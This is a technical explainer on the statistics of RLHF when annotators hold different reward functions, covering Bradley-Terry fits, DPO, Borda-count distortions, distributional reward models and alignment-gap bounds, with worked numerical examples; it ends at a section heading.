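# Learning guarantees for RLHF when annotators have different reward functions

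## Preference data, reward models and annotators who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. People pick the better of two answers to the same question. A statistical procedure turns many such picks into a numerical score, the reward, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high reward. Developers use RLHF because much of what people want from an answer (tact, the right amount of detail, sensible caution) is hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise.

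RLHF usually fits a single reward function to the comparisons made by all annotators. This makes sense if the annotators want the same thing and occasionally make mistakes, but less so if some want long answers and others short ones, or if they disagree about religion or politics. When annotators share one reward function, theorists have proved learning guarantees, which are bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, given the amount and kind of data. It is harder to determine how far these guarantees extend to several types of annotators, each with its own reward function.

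### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the standard pipeline into three stages. In the first, developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good answers that people have written. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x.

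Next come the comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, a and b, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model ties the pick to the reward r:

p(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The fitted reward model is the function r that makes the observed picks most probable (maximum likelihood). In practice it is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

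The last stage trains the policy against this reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β > 0 sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the policy could shift towards strange responses whose reward the fitted model overestimates.

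This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute the formula back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the claimed solution. The term with Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, namely zero, when π equals the claimed solution.

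A smaller β makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward. Take two responses that are equally likely under π_ref, with rewards one point apart. At β = 1 the better one gets 73% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors in combining people's judgements can therefore look minor in the reward but become large in the policy.

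Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the exact solution backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from their difference, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood becomes a function of the policy alone. Training then minimizes the average of

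−log σ( β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)) )

over comparisons in which the annotator picked a. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), for instance, applied this loss in *PRISM-X* to comparisons pooled across a diverse group of people. DPO saves a training stage but keeps the statistical assumption, since a single Bradley–Terry reward still sits inside the formula.

### Why comparisons fix only differences in reward

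Most of the theory works with a linear reward, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a list of d numbers (features) describing the prompt x and response y, and θ is a list of d weights. In a language model, the features typically come from the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B. The reward difference between responses a and b is θ·(φ(x,a) − φ(x,b)), and fitting the reward amounts to logistic regression on feature differences.

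The likelihood depends only on differences in reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses predict the same picks as rewards of 102, 101 and 100, so no amount of data can distinguish them. This ambiguity does no harm when training a policy, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. Theorists remove it by convention, e.g. by requiring the weights in θ to sum to zero.

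Each person's reward has its own arbitrary zero point, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a given answer leaves one person better off than another. The data do determine the scale of each person's reward, but this scale measures consistency. In a Bradley–Terry fit, someone who chooses more erratically looks like someone with smaller reward differences. Annotators also seem to vary in consistency. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates how consistently people of different backgrounds choose, with a coefficient of 0.158 for living in the United States (interval 0.149 to 0.167) and −0.079 for being unsure whether one has used a language model directly.

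### A population of types

Now let the population consist of types u, where everyone of type u shares the reward r_u and the type makes up a share w_u of the population. The shares sum to one. If a randomly drawn annotator compares a with b, then

p(a preferred to b) = Σ_u w_u σ(r_u(a) − r_u(b)),

where the prompt is left out for brevity. This is the mixture model. Each type follows a Bradley–Terry model of its own, and the population shows the weighted average of their probabilities.

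Suppose that 60% of annotators value a long answer 2 points above a short one, and 40% value it 1 point below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group prefers the long answer 88% of the time and the second group 27%, so it wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 27%, or about 64% of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry reward that reproduces this figure puts the long answer 0.56 points above the short one, while the average difference across annotators is 0.8 points. The pooled reward therefore need not equal the average reward.

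How much a researcher can learn about the types depends on what the dataset records besides the picks. The richest datasets attach a party label to every comparison, identifying the person or group whose reward the pick reflects. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, comes close to this. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models, and each rating is linked to a participant with a survey profile. A researcher can treat either each participant or each country as a party.

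Other datasets link several comparisons to an anonymous annotator. One knows which comparisons came from the same person but has to infer that person's type from their choices. PRISM becomes a dataset of this kind if one ignores the annotator profiles and assumes that people with the same profile can belong to different types.

In the least informative datasets, comparisons have no annotator IDs. *MixDPO* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's widely used HH data with PRISM and the similar Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,196 annotators. About 115 annotators produced the HH comparisons, but the public release does not include annotator information for individual samples.

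Knowing which comparisons came from the same annotator helps distinguish a mixed population from a uniform one. In the example of long and short answers, the long answer wins 64% of single comparisons both in the mixed population and in a population of identical annotators with a reward difference of 0.56, so unlinked comparisons cannot separate the two on this question. When each annotator makes two separate comparisons of this kind, about 49% of the mixed population pick the long answer both times, compared with only 40% of the identical annotators.

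The aim of learning can also differ. One aim is a single pooled reward, as in standard RLHF, accepting whatever compromise the fit produces. Another is a reward for each person or type, so that an assistant can answer different users differently. A third is a single policy for everybody, with the compromise chosen openly. This involves learning each party's reward separately, combining the rewards by a stated rule, such as the average or the value to the worst-off party, and training one policy on the result. Party labels make all three aims possible in principle. Without labels, comparisons lead directly only to the pooled reward, and the other two aims need further assumptions.

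### What theory guarantees for a single reward

The natural benchmark is the case in which everybody does share one reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear reward with known features and a true weight vector θ. The length of the feature vectors is at most L and the length of θ at most B, so no reward exceeds LB in size. From n comparisons they compute the maximum-likelihood estimate and then choose a policy by a cautious rule called pessimism. With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of that policy (the expected reward of the best policy minus its own, with no KL penalty in either) is at most

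C × (coverage coefficient) × √(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ√n), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

and C is a universal constant. This is the form for data in which the comparisons determine θ; in other cases a small regularization term enters.

The error shrinks roughly as √(d/n), but its bound also includes a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially in the reward bound LB because γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of LB. Where the curve is nearly flat, annotators almost always pick the same response, so their choices give little information about whether it is better by 5 points or by 6. The factor 1/γ is about 5 at LB = 1 and about 150 at LB = 5. Because it multiplies 1/√n, keeping the same error bound takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons at LB = 5 as at LB = 1.

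A small example helps explain coverage and pessimism. Take one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1. The dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. The 1,000 comparisons give an estimate of the reward gap between A and B that is close to 1, with a margin of error of 0.14 at 95% confidence. In the single comparison of B with C, the annotator picks C with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If the annotator does, maximum likelihood sets C's reward as high as the assumed bound allows, say 3 points above B's. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward then outputs C, the worst response, and loses 2 points relative to A. Adding more comparisons of A with B doesn't reduce the average loss, which stays at about 0.27 × 2 = 0.54.

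A pessimistic learner rates each response by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. For A, that is about 0.86 above B's reward. C's single pick is compatible at the 5% level with a reward as low as 2.9 below B's, so the learner chooses A. Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole weight vectors. They draw an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true θ with high probability, score each policy by its worst value over the ellipsoid, and choose the highest-scoring policy.

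Coverage describes how well the comparisons can be used to estimate the value of the best policy. The coverage coefficient is the length of Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v), where Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the data, φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, and v is a reference point that can be chosen freely. With B as the reference point, the coefficient for A is 1.0 in the small case. If C were the best response, the coefficient would be about 32. Each further comparison of A with B would then raise it as fast as 1/√n falls, so the bound would never shrink. Pessimism needs good coverage of only the best policy.

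Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can outperform the plain estimate by constructing a problem with four responses. In this problem, the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant multiple of the coverage coefficient times √(d/n) across all problems with a given level of coverage. This lower bound has no exponential term, so it does not establish that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

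Later work has weakened the case for pessimism when the KL penalty is part of the objective. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that the plain estimate then suffices. It needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to reach suboptimality ε, again with coverage of a single policy, whereas the √(d/n) rate implies 1/ε². This is possible because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the exact solution for the policy keeps the probability of any response within a factor e^(1/β) of its probability under π_ref, so one lucky pick for C cannot shift all the probability to C. The factor grows exponentially in 1/β, so it offers little protection when β is small.

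All of these theorems assume one true θ. A population of annotator types with different reward functions has no single true θ, so a model fit to their pooled comparisons can at best approach a compromise between the types. Coverage then depends on which types supplied the comparisons as well as how many comparisons the dataset contains.

### Evidence that annotators differ

At least some of the disagreement between annotators is noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical items twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. One annotator scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A Bradley–Terry model can represent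 this inconsistency as a small difference in reward. But Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some ratings express no preference at all. If they are right, a personal reward fitted to those ratings doesn't represent any preference.

Part of the disagreement persists across conversations. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people, comparing only ratings that the same person gave to answers to the same prompt. Length had the largest weight, with one standard deviation more length associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on average. This weight differed between people, and the differences were stable. People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments on their other conversations gave length less weight, even when only earlier conversations were counted. A passing mood that affected both a rating and the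 comment beside it would not produce this pattern.

Preferences that people state in words seem to last even longer. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier, in 2023, about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92.0% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 46.8% chose to edit it.

It is much less clear whether the available data are good enough to make use of these differences. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, personal information raised the accuracy of predicting held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate their individual weights well. Kirk and colleagues had the returning participants talk to four models without telling them which was which. After the opening response,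 participants chose the individually tuned model as their favourite in 31.8% of trials and the model trained on pooled preferences in 28.5%. The two models' ratings differed by 1.46 points on a 100-point scale.

The most discouraging result comes from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), which splits each person's reward into a part common to everyone and a personal part. Deleting the personal parts made no meaningful difference to held-out accuracy on Community Alignment (a change of −0.0007, with a spread of 0.0019). The method can find personal rewards when they are strong. On synthetic annotators with planted preferences, a person's own fitted reward was more accurate than another person's by 0.40, and injecting an artificial preference into the PRISM data raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83. Eldagla and colleagues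 accept that they may have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their features encode differently. But they still found no gain among the 141 people who had at least 200 comparisons each, so a shortage of data per person is probably not the whole explanation.

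## What one reward model learns from pooled comparisons

When a developer discards the annotators' identities and fits one reward to all their comparisons, the fit converges to a single function, the pooled reward, as comparisons accumulate. This happens even if the annotators belong to types with quite different rewards. The pooled reward depends partly on which responses the annotators compared.

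### Maximum likelihood as a projection

Take a single prompt. Let q_ab be the share of comparisons that put response a against response b, and let p_ab be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks a. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the reward r that minimizes

Σ q_ab [ −p_ab log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − (1 − p_ab) log σ(r(b) − r(a)) ],

where the sum runs over pairs. Now add and subtract H(p_ab) inside each bracket, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The bracket becomes

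H(p_ab) + KL(p_ab ‖ σ(r(a) − r(b))),

with KL(p ‖ s) = p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)), the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that does so with probability s. H measures how unpredictable the picks are, and no choice of r affects it. Maximum likelihood therefore minimizes the divergence from the population's choice probabilities to those of a Bradley–Terry model, averaged over pairs with the weights q_ab. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove this for any source of comparisons, including mixtures of types. Statisticians call such a fit a projection, because it finds the member of the Bradley–Terry family closest to the truth.

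If some reward reproduces every p_ab, the smallest divergence is zero and the fit recovers that reward. Otherwise, the model is misspecified and the smallest divergence is positive. More data then remove the random error around the projection but do not change the projection itself.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on two versions of synthetic preferences over 16 items. One version followed a Bradley–Terry model. They perturbed the other so that no single reward could reproduce it, but kept the projection the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward's error relative to the projection fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in the perturbed version, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the Bradley–Terry version, the average error in choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points, so part of the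 remaining 6.6 points is estimation error. But the gap between the two versions did not narrow (3.3 points at the start, 3.9 at the end).

The same paper offers a way to understand when a single reward suffices. If the winning response in each record is drawn from one distribution and the losing response is drawn independently from another, a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model could have arisen this way. A mixture of annotator types tends to break the independence, because the winning response gives information about who was choosing and therefore about what that person would reject.

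### A mixture that no single reward reproduces

Three responses, A, B and C, are enough to show the failure. Suppose half of the annotators assign them rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half assign 0, 0 and 2. The first type picks A over B with probability σ(2) = 0.881 and the second with probability 0.5, so A wins 69.0% of these comparisons in the pooled data. B beats C 50% of the time because the two types' opposite preferences cancel. A beats C with probability (0.982 + 0.119)/2, or 55.1%.

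In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of picking one option over another, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference in their rewards. These differences add up, so the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Here the pooled log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0 for B over C, which sum to 0.80, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.20. No single reward function fits all three, even though each annotator type follows a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

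The best single reward has to spread the discrepancy over the three pairs, with less on pairs that appear more often in the data. The table shows the fit when the three pairs are equally frequent and when 80% of comparisons are between A and C, with 10% for each of the other pairs.

| Pair | Difference in average reward | Pooled log-odds | Fitted difference, equal frequencies | Fitted difference, 80% A–C |
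|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Both fits put C above B, although annotators split evenly between B and C and the two responses have the same average reward. The sampling scheme changes the size of the fitted reward differences, which affects the trained policy. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against C by about 53 under the first scheme and by about 11 under the second, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both. When a single reward is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how fast the estimate converges, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

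A different projection can make the target independent of the sampling. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores by a least-squares fit to the log-odds in which every pair counts equally. In the example, this gives differences of 0.60, −0.20 and 0.40 however often each pair occurs. The method must estimate the log-odds for every pair, which is feasible for a short list of items but harder for free-form responses, where most pairs never occur.

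### How the pooled winner can have the lower average reward

Weighting the pairs differently does nothing about a second problem, which appears with only two responses. Suppose that 60% of annotators value A 2 points above B and 40% value it 4 points below. This 60/40 population will serve as the running example. The average difference in reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average. But the probability that a random annotator picks A is

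0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.528 + 0.007 = 0.536.

The pooled reward for A is higher by 0.143, the log-odds of this figure. A policy trained on this reward shifts towards A, which makes the 40% worse off.

This happens because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero and flattens further out. Near zero, the average of the probabilities reflects the average of the rewards. If all the rewards in the example are divided by ten, the pooled difference is −0.038, against a true average of −0.040. Further out, an annotator who dislikes A by 4 points already rejects it 98% of the time, so one who dislikes it by 8 points can hardly reject it more often. The majority's 2-point preference alone gives A a 52.8% share, so A wins the pooled comparison however strongly the minority objects. The pooled order flips when the rewards reach about 66% of their stated size, where the differences are 1.3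 and −2.6.

Shirali and colleagues approximate the distortion with a Taylor expansion. The pooled probability is approximately σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V, where m is the mean difference in reward across annotators and V is its variance. Standard training in effect drops the second term. In the running example, m = −0.4 and V = 8.64, which gives 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.61. The second term moves the estimate in the right direction but overshoots the true value of 0.536, so the expansion is inaccurate when types disagree this much.

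Variance in annotators' rewards cannot by itself reverse the order of two responses. If the differences in reward are spread symmetrically around their mean, the response with the higher average reward always wins the majority of pooled comparisons, because each annotator on one side of the mean has a counterpart equally far on the other side. A reversal needs an asymmetric distribution, typically one where a majority mildly prefers one response and a minority strongly prefers the other.

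No other algorithm can recover the average reward from the same data either. As in the example of long and short answers, identical annotators could have made the same picks. Here, each would value A by 0.143 more than the other response, so their average would favour A. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the average can't be recovered when annotators always pick the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of choice. The result covers only comparisons without annotator IDs.

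### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative, rather than by their average reward. Their result applies to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a pick but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's type or the instruction the annotator was following. The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.

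Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to each response. It also allows a small penalty on squared rewards. Without the penalty, a best fit may not exist, because if a response wins every comparison, raising its reward always increases the likelihood of the data.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of a more general version, in which both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution D. The Borda count of a is then the average of p_ab over b drawn from D. Differentiating the loss with respect to r(a) and setting the result to zero gives

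average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of p_ab = Borda(a).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response a, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, though he assumed that a single set of strengths generated the results.

Independent sampling matters for the last step. Suppose that all annotators share one reward, with values 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four responses, and that most comparisons are between the first and second responses or between the third and fourth. The second response then wins about 27% of its comparisons and the third about 73%, so raw win rates rank the third higher. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second higher because it accounts for the strength of the opponents, provided that a few comparisons link the two pairs. Sampling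 is independent when a developer draws both answers separately from one language model, but not when an answer is paired with an edited version of itself.

The higher a response's Borda count, the larger the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Shirali and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO.

#### Where Borda count and average reward agree

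Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the pooled reward orders responses correctly by average reward. Each annotator's reward for a response can be written as the response's average reward across annotators plus a personal deviation. The pooled order is correct if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, and their differences are not concentrated away from zero. The difference between two deviations is then symmetric, which rules out the lopsidedness of the running example. The condition describes idiosyncratic taste or careless rating quite well, but it describes organised disagreement badly, since people who differ over religion, say, will disagree far more about some responses than about others.

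When the condition fails, the order can be wrong even if the majority is right about every pair. In a counterexample from the same paper, 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The average values of a, b and c are 6, 2.8 and 2. A 60% majority prefers a to b and to c, and 90% prefer b to c. But b's large majority over c raises its Borda count to 0.60, compared with 0.57 for a (counting a response against itself as a tie), and the pooled reward ranks b first.

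Borda count thus tends to favour responses that few people mind over responses that some love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people who judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and the medium one has an average of 1, yet the pooled reward favours the medium one. The effect is tiny here because the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. The pooled reward therefore puts it only 0.013 points ahead, and even at β = 0.1 the policy would hardly change.

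Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, so the pooled reward ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the counterexample above, this would correctly rank a first, since a has the highest average reward. In the running example, it makes the distortion worse because it treats A's 53.6% majority as unanimous.

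### How much the choice of pairs matters

Sampling can change the order of the learned rewards, although in the example with rewards (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) it changed only the sizes of the differences. Shirali and colleagues take two equally common annotator types with rewards (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for three responses. The second response has a higher average reward (5) than the first (4.5). If the first two responses are sampled equally often and the third makes up 2% of the samples, the second also has a higher pooled reward than the first. If the third makes up 4%, the first has the higher pooled reward.

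A change this small is enough because the first two responses are almost tied, with the first winning 49.8% of their direct comparisons. Comparisons with the third response break the near-tie, since the first beats it 57% of the time and the second only 52%. Near-ties may be common when types disagree strongly, because the logistic curve maps strong preferences to probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes the pooled win rate close to the share of annotators who prefer each response.

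To see how often this could matter outside constructed cases, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated political groups as types, estimated each group's reward for each answer option, and looked for a sampling distribution that would change the Borda order obtained under uniform sampling. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed in 136 of these. Half of the cases required moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others. For the remaining 80% of questions, no sampling distribution could change the order. They inferred these rewards from survey answers under an assumed model of choice and did not train a language model on them.

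Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding near-copies of a response to the pool has the same effect as sampling it more often. The number of paraphrases can therefore influence how the reward ranks unrelated answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and coauthors that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one share. If similar responses have similar choice probabilities, adding a near-copy then barely changes the fitted rewards. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

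The Borda result also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, which can introduce errors. In the running example, suppose A and B differ by one unit of a feature that 60% of annotators value at 2 and 40% at −4, and add a second feature that everybody values at 0.1 per unit. Suppose also that half of the comparisons involve one unit of the first feature, and the other half involve half a unit of the first together with one unit of the second. The pooled log-odds are 0.143 and 0.009. A linear reward matches both exactly with weights of 0.143 and −0.063, so it penalizes a feature that every annotator likes. This happens because the logistic curve compresses the minority's objection more in the first kind of comparison than in the second, and the weight on the second feature absorbs the difference.

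Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and coauthors about linear rewards fitted with any of a broad class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss. It shows that every annotator can prefer one response to another while the fitted reward ranks them the other way. This can happen even if the learner sees every annotator's choice on every pair. It cannot happen when each response gets its own unconstrained score, because a unanimously preferred response always has the higher Borda count.

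### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to make the disagreement visible by having the reward model output a probability distribution for each response instead of one number. In one version of this distributional preference learning, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If the rewards of a and b are independent draws from their normal distributions, a beats b with probability

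Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training maximizes the likelihood of the picks under this formula. A second version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced reward values. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, so it should persist with unlimited data.

In a synthetic test, responses were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's reward equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, the reward was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks responses at 0.9 and 0.4 equally even though their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.4. The distributional model correctly predicted a large spread in reward for responses above 0.8.

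The larger experiment used Anthropic's HH data, in which some annotators had looked for the more helpful response and others for the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which instruction applied, so Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B as a reward model and tested it on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

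| Reward model trained on both kinds of labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten reward values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten reward values, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

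Learning distributions did not help by itself. When responses were ranked by mean reward, both versions chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking responses by a pessimistic value did help. This value is the reward that a response exceeds with 99% probability, which penalizes responses that the two instructions judge differently. The method was better at detecting hidden context. The visible text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in reward for the models trained on one kind of label, and 0.53 for the model trained on both. But the experimenters had created this hidden context by mixing two instructions, which is probably easier to detect than differences between people.

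The method cannot avoid the impossibility result. In the running example, the formula has to reproduce a probability of 0.536, so the estimated mean must be higher for A than for B, whatever the standard deviations. The model also treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws, whereas a real annotator judges both according to the same tastes.

### What standard errors and convergence rates still mean

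A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across datasets collected in the same way. It is still meaningful when the model is misspecified, but the resulting confidence interval is for the projection. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B in the running example, each from a different annotator, the 95% interval for the difference in reward runs from about 0.10 to 0.18. This interval contains the pooled value of 0.143. The average difference of −0.4 is far outside it, and more data would exclude that value more firmly.

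The usual formula for the standard error also assumes that the model is correct. The standard correction, often called the sandwich formula, comes from Halbert White's 1982 work on misspecified models. It replaces the variation that the model predicts with the variation in the data. For the three-response mixture with equally frequent pairs, the two differ by at most 6% on any pair, so the correction is minor.

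Reusing the same annotators matters far more. Suppose 100 annotators, drawn at random from the 60/40 population, each compare A with B 50 times. If we treat the 5,000 picks as independent, the standard error of A's win rate is 0.7 percentage points, and A's lead over 50% looks like five standard errors. The actual standard error is about 4.2 points, mostly because the number of annotators of each type varies from sample to sample. B would come out ahead in roughly one dataset in five.

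Finite-sample bounds carry over in the same sense. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the distance between the observed and limiting Borda counts when n users each label d independently sampled pairs. The bound applies once the total number of comparisons, nd, is large enough, and the number required grows as the least common response becomes rarer. With ten responses, the rarest of which makes up 1% of the sample, a 95% guarantee requires about 4,800 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues bound the squared error in reward differences by a term that shrinks with the number of comparisons, divided by a measure of connectivity. In the linear model, this measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of feature differences, so it plays much the same role as coverage. Their main theorem assumes that a correct reward exists, and an appendix treats the case where none does.

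Another experiment measured connectivity on real data. It trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all of them on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy and the one trained on HH reached 74.0%, although the HH model separated responses by larger reward differences. SHP had more than four times HH's connectivity to the test data. Four datasets are too few to establish a general relation between connectivity and accuracy, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than people.

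Such rates describe convergence to the pooled reward, so the loss in average reward can grow with more data. In the running example, a learner that outputs whichever response won more comparisons, each from a new annotator, has an expected loss in average reward of 0.21 points after one comparison, 0.31 after 101 and 0.40 after 1,001. The loss grows because more data make the learner more likely to choose A, which has the lower average reward. A pessimistic learner also chooses A after 10,000 comparisons, because even the lowest plausible value for A's lead is then about 0.10.

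## How badly a pooled reward can serve a subgroup

A policy trained on the pooled reward usually differs from the policy that each type of annotator would get from its own reward. If everyone were of type u, training would maximize F_u(π) = E_π[r_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Let π_u be the policy that maximizes F_u. The alignment gap of a policy π for type u, F_u(π_u) − F_u(π), measures how much type u loses when π is used instead of π_u. An exact formula for this gap lets us separate the loss due to pooling from the loss that any shared policy would cause.

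### An exact formula for the alignment gap

The formula follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem, which Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, also use to define suboptimality. For type u, with Z_u(x) as the normalizing constant, substituting that solution back into the objective gives

F_u(π) = E[β log Z_u(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_u).

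The first term equals F_u(π_u), because the divergence of π_u from itself is zero. Therefore

alignment gap = β KL(π ‖ π_u).

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves the same identity for multi-step decision problems, where the divergence compares whole paths. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that if a developer can choose only from a limited class of policies, the best choice is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the unrestricted optimum.

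The identity holds for every policy π, whatever data or method produced it. The identity averages over prompts, so two groups that disagree about one prompt in a hundred can have small alignment gaps and still get bad answers to those prompts.

Because of the order of the two policies inside the divergence, a group loses little when π leaves out some of its favourite responses, but a lot when π often gives responses that the group strongly rejects. Suppose a group likes two responses equally and wants no others. If π always gives the first of the two, the group's gap is β log 2, or 0.69 at β = 1. If a group instead wants only one response, and π replaces it half the time with a response that π_u would give once in a million cases, the gap is 6.2 at the same β.

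### The price of pooling and the price of sharing a policy

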